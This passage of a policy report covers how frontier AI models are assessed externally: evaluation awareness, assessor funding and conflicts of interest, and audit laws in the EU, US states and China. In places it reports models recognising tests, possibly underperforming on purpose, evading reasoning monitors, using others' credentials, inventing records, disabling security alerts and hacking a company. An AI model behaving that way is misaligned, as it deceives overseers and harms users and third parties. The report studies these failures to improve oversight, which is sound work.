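| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

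GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but in most runs it never mentioned an alignment test. The first column probably overstates how often the model noticed a test, because it may not have considered the question until it was asked. But an assessor who finds no mention of a test in the reasoning can't assume that the model believed the situation was real.

Recognising a test can make a model look better than it is. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This explained part, but not all, of the model's improvement over earlier ones. Anthropic saw no sign of deceptive intent. It guessed that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles, though that would still make the results a poor guide to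 behaviour elsewhere.

Models can also do worse in a test than in real work, according to a study that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. They compared six models' results on a test about respecting warnings with their results in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

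Success apparently depended on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the latter case, they may have taken the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

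Assessors therefore cannot correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help a customer choose between two models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate for both.

### Why finding a danger is firmer evidence

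Testers can show that Heron is able to produce working instructions for a weapon by getting it to do so once. To show that it cannot, they would have to account for every wording, tool and attacker they did not try. Too few tests, too little time or poor elicitation can cause testers to miss a danger, but not to find one that doesn't exist. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own staff later found new jailbreaks, and the earlier results did not make that discovery less valid.

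Other people can check a reported danger by repeating the test that revealed it, but checking a result that found no danger requires another search. Reported dangers still need checking, because the scoring software may be wrong or the model may have treated a simulation as a game. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, more time reduces both false alarms and missed dangers because testers can repeat their work.

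A confirmed danger may also be very rare in practice. OpenAI uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour in its models, and how much they find depends on their access and computing power. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the results do not show how often the problems occur in real use. A developer can reasonably dispute how urgent such a finding is, but can no longer say that its model never behaves that way.

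### When several assessors agree

Suppose Heron has a weakness that any one team has a 40% chance of finding. If five teams search independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If they all run the same test in the same way, they will succeed or fail together, so the chance is still 60%. In either case, if all five miss it, Northlake could advertise five favourable assessments.

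AISI used a version of Petri, an automated tool for testing alignment, to simulate the hacking exercises in its assessment of Astra. Anthropic also tests models with Petri. Sharing a good tool saves work, but both organisations may miss whatever it handles badly. In one trial, Anthropic had models from three developers judge each conversation that Petri produced. This protects against one judge's quirks but not against an unconvincing scenario, because all three judges read the same conversation.

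Assessors can also agree on a wrong result because they share a source. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed several of its published test scores within about a day of announcing Astra. Some of Astra's figures improved and some for Anthropic's models got worse. Nearly three weeks after the release, OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which came from a wrongly configured test. If three raters had copied the original numbers, they would have agreed with one another and all been wrong. Similarly, a statement about safeguards that every assessor takes from the same company is only one piece of evidence, however many reports repeat it.

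Disagreement between assessors can be more informative than agreement. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved little in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected some of OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed. The two sets of tests may also have measured different skills. Either way, someone who had seen only OpenAI's results would not have known that there was a discrepancy. Other results only appear to conflict. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for hacking, while Irregular saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. They can both be right because the older model was already very strong.

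### What assessors can do about it

Using varied methods mainly helps to correct blind spots that similar assessments share. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Fixed tests allow comparisons between models but cover only known problems. The agents can change a task and try again, and they have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. More realistic scenarios help with models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic found fewer signs of this awareness after making Petri's scenarios more plausible.

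Sampling only from risky conversations can help testers find rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only within a risky 1% of them. Its rate within that group is one in 100,000, so testers who take a million conversations from the group should see about ten failures, compared with an average of 0.1 in a million ordinary conversations. They can then multiply the rate they find by 1% to estimate the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work, but it depends on correctly guessing which conversations are risky.

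Deeper access corrects weak elicitation and can show how a behaviour arose. Six researchers from Apollo are due to work inside OpenAI on a pilot project with access to relevant code, training results and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine their own safety controls, which tests of a finished model can seldom show. OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

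Outsiders without access to a company's logs can still replay conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed chats from a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and in 63.9% of cases correctly predicted which of two models would do better. OpenAI's recent private data gave more accurate estimates, but a less accurate forecast from outsiders is still a useful check on the company's own.

Repeated tests reduce the uncertainty from small samples and can show whether a result still holds after an update. If no failures are found, increasing the number of tests from 300 to 3,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. More tests don't correct a bias that all the tests share, so 3,000 unrealistic requests may give a more precise estimate that is still wrong. Using new questions in each round would also limit contamination.

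Monitoring after release most directly addresses the difference between tests and real use. For example, OpenAI's internal monitoring caught an agent disabling security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Few testers would have thought of that scenario. Monitoring also lets developers compare their forecasts with what happened. But it detects failures only after they have occurred, and it misses some. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning.

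Narrower conclusions stop people from reading too much into the evidence, though they don't make it any stronger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models are safe, and much easier to defend. After 300 tests with no harmful answers, Heron's assessors could write that the version they tested, with its filters on, probably gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests like the ones they tried. They would also need to list the kinds of request they tried, so that a hospital or a bank could check whether the list covers the kinds it makes.

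## Who does the assessing, and who pays?

A few hundred specialists in a few dozen organisations assess frontier AI, and donors, governments and the developers themselves pay for the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated the number of specialists in January 2026. Andrew Freedman gave the number of organisations to NPR in September. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private assessors. If 300 people work in 36 organisations, the average is about eight per organisation.

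### A small field with new money

METR is one of the larger nonprofits, with around 35 employees (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). It received about $17 million in October 2024 (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024) and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 (METR, *Updates*). The money comes from foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

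METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says the organisation is short of talent, not money, although it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. A rough calculation supports her claim about money. If each employee costs $600,000 a year with overheads, 35 employees cost $21 million a year, and $71 million would pay for them for more than three years.

Other nonprofits have less money. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of its donors work at leading AI companies, while METR does not accept gifts from employees of such companies. SecureBio received a grant from the AI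 Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Commercial assessors usually work for the developer, as Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, does for Anthropic. Government institutes don't need fees, but they have to hire from the same small pool of people, and they can be unstable. The head of the American institute, CAISI, resigned in the summer of 2026 after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

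### How many developers could they cover?

The number of developers that this workforce could assess in a year is roughly

developers covered = (*W* × *s* × 12) / *m*

where *W* is the number of specialists, *s* is the share of their time that goes into assessments, and *m* is the number of staff-months that each developer needs. Suppose there are 300 specialists and they spend half their time on assessments, with research, fundraising and management taking up the rest. That gives 1,800 staff-months a year.

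METR's projects suggest values for *m*. Its study of research speed at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, or about 10 staff-months, and answered a single question. Its test of OpenAI's internal monitoring took two people three weeks, or about 1.4 staff-months if both worked full-time.

| Work at each developer in a year | Staff-months | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| A three-week test of monitoring by two people | 1.4 | About 1,300 |
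| One study as long as METR's on research speed | 10 | 180 |
| Five such studies, each on a different risk | 50 | 36 |
| One embedded team of six | 72 | 25 |
| Five embedded teams of six, each on a different risk | 360 | 5 |

The field could therefore give all 25 developers in the pooled list a fairly serious examination, but it could staff thorough, year-round coverage at only about five. These figures are optimistic because they treat specialists as interchangeable, when a virologist, for example, cannot check how a company guards its data centres. METR's six embedded staff at Anthropic are equivalent to about a quarter of the 25 technical staff named on METR's website. The other 19 could form only three more such teams, even if METR dropped all its other work.

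The new money changes the estimate less than its size suggests. If METR doubled its staff to 70, the field would gain 210 staff-months a year under the same assumptions, enough to assess about four more developers at 50 staff-months each. AI tools may let the same staff do more. METR already uses a large amount of free computing from AI companies in its research and engineering, but this gives it another reason to stay on good terms with them.

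### Dependence without a fee

An assessor that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's cooperation. If a tester publishes a harsh report on Northlake's Heron model, Northlake can invite someone else to test the next one. METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with non-public models and its free computing encourage a cordial relationship with the companies. It added that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

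Readers know about these ties because METR disclosed them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company's press release about the evaluations addressed the possible conflict of interest.

The clearest evidence that dependence can affect an assessment comes from METR's investigation, with Redwood Research, of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The researchers planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said their judgement calls were shaped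 by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. This concern is understandable and would have existed whether or not OpenAI paid them.

The prospect of a future job can have a similar effect. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes a run of outside experts joining AI companies, including Dean Ball, a co-author of the January audit paper, who went to OpenAI. It also reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor in a comparable subject. Most people with the necessary skills have met or worked with the people they would assess. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships.

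The money can also be hard to trace. In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass alleged that wealth from Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helps fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, so it remains an allegation. But it points to a possible gap in funding rules, because a ban on gifts from AI companies and their employees would not by itself cover a donor who only owns shares in one.

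In its 2026 company survey, the Future of Life Institute asked six questions about external testing before release, including questions about financial, governance and commercial ties between companies and their testers. One kind of tie can exist without the others. A developer might pay its tester a fee (a financial tie), have one of the tester's directors on its board (a governance tie), or sell its models through the tester's consulting arm (a commercial tie). A tester could truthfully say that it takes no fees while having both of the other ties. Asking testers the same questions would help check the companies' answers.

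### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

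Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms for METR much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

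| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Assessor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly dispute a redaction but cannot reveal the redacted material. This right protects their conclusions better than their evidence, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November study showed.

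Starting a new assessor on a lower tier makes some sense, since the company doesn't yet know how the assessor handles secrets. But SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This puts pressure on SecureBio to be lenient, because it is judging Anthropic's work shortly before Anthropic decides whether to promote it. Publishing fixed criteria for promotion in advance would reduce that pressure.

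Other terms under discussion in October could worsen the shortage of assessors. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but a specialist who could have compared several companies would see only one. Another proposal would have company employees observe evaluators at work, which could discourage staff from talking to them frankly. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers called for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

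OpenAI's plans were less advanced. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on 12 September that the company would expand access for outside evaluators, and on 9 October it said it was completing contracts with them. The six Apollo researchers due to work inside OpenAI are part of the same shift towards embedded assessment.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigation by METR and Redwood. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

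Balesni gave a similar account, writing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access. All three regard the stated reasons as pretexts, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

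OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It said that each had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a company statement that an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust not described in the employees' letter. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders have no good way to decide between the accounts.

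The dispute could affect assessments whichever account is correct. Even an evaluator with a login needs staff to explain which records exist and what they mean, and the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid. If OpenAI is right, it had a legitimate reason to act, but other employees still need to know exactly what they may tell an evaluator. A written list of permitted disclosures would help, as would a way for evaluators to learn of a contact's dismissal from someone other than the company.

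### What happened in other industries

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing huge debts. The damage to Andersen's reputation then drove away its clients, but too late to help Enron's investors. The policy analyst Keller Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI assessment could have the same problem, since a government would hesitate to ban one of the few teams able to do the work.

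Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If an analyst refused to give a package the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl argues that the agencies had a strong incentive to give in, because they would lose business immediately if they were strict, while any penalty for leniency was years away.

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the American regulator, and their deep access did not protect them from pressure by managers. Accenture's embedded team will be somewhat better placed because its members have another employer, but Anthropic still funds their work. METR's team also has deep access, but its members draw no salary from the developer they assess.

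The best evidence about how to fix the problem comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 233 of 473 factories for two years. Each of the 233 got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

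Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors missed at least 52 of every 59 factories over the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories.

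The auditors came from the same profession in both groups, so incentives mainly explain the old results. But the researchers changed several things together, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeated measurements. AI assessments are also harder to check. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, and a second team can rerun a hacking test, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe.

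### Should there be a market for auditors?

Freedman wants governments to set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license "independent verification organisations" to check whether AI developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. As Scholl describes the argument, this would keep technical facts apart from political decisions, and competition would push the organisations to improve the science of measuring safety.

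Freedman's approach is attractive in a field this small. A public institute that pays government salaries may never hire enough people, whereas private firms could grow quickly if developers had a reason to buy their services. Different firms might also try different methods and find different faults.

Scholl thinks the firms would compete on speed and price instead. A developer that wants a certificate can get one from the cheapest organisation that meets the minimum standard. In many markets the buyer would object, since a building's owner, for example, doesn't want it to burn down. But a company that buys an AI model may prefer fewer restrictions, because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Scholl also doubts that separating facts from politics would work, and points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept vaccines out of politics.

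The disagreement depends largely on whether the government would catch a lenient firm in time. Suppose leniency brings a firm extra income *g* each year, the government has a probability *q* of detecting it, and losing the licence would cost the firm *L*. Leniency pays whenever

*g* > *q* × *L*

If a firm gains $2 million a year from leniency and its licence is worth $20 million, a 5% chance of detection gives an expected loss of only $1 million, so leniency is profitable. Regular rechecks that raised the chance of detection to 25% would increase the expected loss to $5 million. For the rating agencies, that chance was close to zero until the crash.

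Random assignment would reduce *g* instead, because a lenient firm would no longer win extra clients. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That is true if every firm gets an equal share of the work. But an administrator could make firms compete on accuracy by giving more assignments to those whose results survive rechecks, much as the Gujarat researchers paid more for accuracy. This would work better for test results and factual claims than for broad judgements about risk, so Scholl's objection still has force for those judgements, which matter most.

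### Four ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. There are four main candidates for the payment model.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money is available at once, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | It can reward a lenient auditor with more work |
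| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor misses a fault that leads to a claim | They have little reason to look for harms they do not cover |
| A levy on all developers | No single company can cut off an auditor's income | Somebody has to collect the money and choose the auditors |
| The state | Assessors need no commercial clients and can work with secret information | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |

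Insurance may be the quickest alternative to arrange, because it needs no new regulator. Brundage told Fortune, as quoted by The Decoder, that insurers could demand an audit before covering an AI developer or a business that relies heavily on AI. An insurer would want the audit to be accurate, at least about ordinary losses. But if a policy pays at most $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the insurer bears 0.1% of the damage. It would have good reason to check for faulty medical advice, but much less reason to pay for months of work on an extremely rare disaster. Insurers also stand to gain from a market in AI policies, and AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company.

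A levy would not have to be large. Assessing 25 developers for 50 staff-months each would take 1,250 staff-months, or about 104 specialists working full-time for a year. At $600,000 per specialist, the annual cost before computing would be $62.5 million, less than METR raised in six months. Developers could easily afford this. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026. An independent body could assign the auditors and pay for rechecks.

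For most assessments, a levy with assigned auditors looks better than direct payment, because it comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The state is better placed to pay for tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons, and donors can keep funding work that no official body has thought to commission. Training enough assessors will take time under any of these arrangements. Until then, a developer that hires a dozen of the best specialists for its own safety team may improve its products but leave fewer outside specialists to assess them.

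## What do laws and agreements require?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get an outside assessment before releasing a frontier model. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to outside evaluations, with two exceptions. Most other rules either require disclosure or set standards for auditors that developers don't have to hire.

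### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act lets them do the evaluations themselves.

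Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own internal tests. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way.

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that has already been fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. If biologists had already tested Heron, Northlake could avoid hiring them again to test Heron Mini, which is a sensible way to save evaluators' time. But Northlake makes the comparison itself, and a quick benchmark may miss an ability that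 a longer test would reveal.

The other exception applies when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The field has only a few hundred specialists, so some searches will probably fail, especially when several developers are about to release models at once.

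The public may see little of the results. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a full report on each model, including any reports from outside evaluators. They only have to publish a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about evaluators. Meta publicly refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. The Act still applies to all of them if they offer such models in Europe, and under its timetable the Commission could start fining companies in August 2026.

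### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European figure. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

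A company can therefore comply by stating that no outsiders took part. That statement would still help raters, who often cannot tell whether a company that mentions no outside tests had none or did not disclose them. But the law sets no minimum for the testers' access or time, so a company could report outside involvement whether testers spent three days with a chatbot or three months inside the company.

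California does not publish all the information it receives under the law. Companies and members of the public can report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law (Governor of California, 2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, found no equivalent audits in the other two laws.

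### The audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, goes further but uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It passed with strong support from both parties, by 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

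From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the definition if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish a framework, follow it and report on its models. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

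The audit tests whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass. But the law requires every framework to cover ten subjects, including internal use of models and protection against theft. An honest audit could therefore examine parts of a company that tests of a chatbot don't cover.

The company may choose and pay its auditor, but it cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules would exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company, but not one who hopes to be hired again. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies.

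The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe their methods, the information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The law does not require an assurance level, but readers could use these details to estimate one. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, so the regulator may know no more than the public about the most sensitive points. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so one begun in late 2028 might not become public until 2029.

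The penalties look small next to the cost of a thorough audit. Fifty staff-months of work at $600,000 a year per specialist would cost

(50 / 12) × $600,000 = $2.5 million

The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an audit costs $2.5 million, a developer that cared only about money might skip its first audit and pay for its second. Legal trouble and bad publicity will probably deter well-known companies from doing this, and a narrower compliance audit may cost much less.

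Legislators disagreed about whether enough auditors exist. Rewind 93.5 reported that Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, pointed to small specialist firms and large international accounting firms. Lawmakers still delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. After hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, they also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets.

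### California's rules for auditors

California has instead regulated auditors before requiring any developer to be audited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors.

#### Voluntary designation

An auditor seeking designation under SB 813 applies to California's Government Operations Agency and describes its qualifications and methods. According to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the auditor can manage conflicts of interest and reach its conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. The auditor may charge that company market rates, but not a fee that depends on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for withdrawing designation,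 for example from an auditor that made false statements in its reports or had poor cybersecurity.

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, and the incentive to do so is weak. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge could treat a careful audit as evidence that the company had been responsible, but the company could still lose. Andrew Freedman of Fathom had in mind much stronger legal protection for certified developers.

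An earlier version of the bill would also have gone further on standards. The California State Assembly described plans for a new commission to set minimum standards for compliance and more advanced standards for safety. The final law leaves this work to an existing agency, which must consult companies, auditors and outside experts.

#### Compulsory registration

From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency that registers auditors will publish information about each one and investigate complaints. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years and state the limits of each audit, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. They may not evaluate their own earlier work. Licensed accountants in good standing can meet some of these requirements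 by following their profession's own rules.

AB 1405 restricts moves from companies to their auditors more tightly than moves from auditors to the companies they audit. An audit firm cannot assign someone to an audit if they were responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Auditors cannot seek or take a job with the company during the audit, but they can as soon as it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months before accepting one.

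The register will also cover less than its name suggests. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A nonprofit that tests whether Heron can help build a weapon may not be conducting a covered audit, so its name might never appear in the register. The law requires the state to publish details of the auditors, but the audit report goes to the company that hired them. A reader could therefore confirm that an auditor was registered without finding out whether it had ever examined Northlake.

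#### Earlier deadlines and proposals for more

Nine days after signing the laws, the governor brought some of their deadlines forward. Under the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires. It must also set up the register by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

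The order also asked for advice on stricter laws. The resulting report, published in November, proposes that licensed verification organisations test advanced models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that it also proposes letting state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. This change would bring California closer to the system that worked for factory inspections in Gujarat. The proposals are not binding, and legislators cannot introduce bills to enact them until they return on 7 December 2026.

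### Washington's accord and unfinished bills

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. Companies promise four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team that checks those safeguards, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duty, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

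The signatories lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company can therefore decide what counts as an adequate evaluation. Its board will see the results, but the public has no right to see them.

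The accord may still have had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups and said the work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is close to what the accord describes. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. That may improve the models, but it is more technical help than a check on OpenAI's controls. OpenAI was also under pressure from security incidents and a lawsuit by California, so the accord was probably not its only reason for signing.

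Congress has considered firmer rules but has not passed any. The FRONTIER Act, as it stood in September, would require an independent organisation to decide whether a large developer's safety measures were strict enough for catastrophic risks. Developers would also have to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents. OpenAI supported the audit requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

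Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares it with two newer proposals. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside a federal system.

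### Security assessments in China

China requires more checks before release than any American state does, but mainly for different dangers. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. This covers most general chatbots. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

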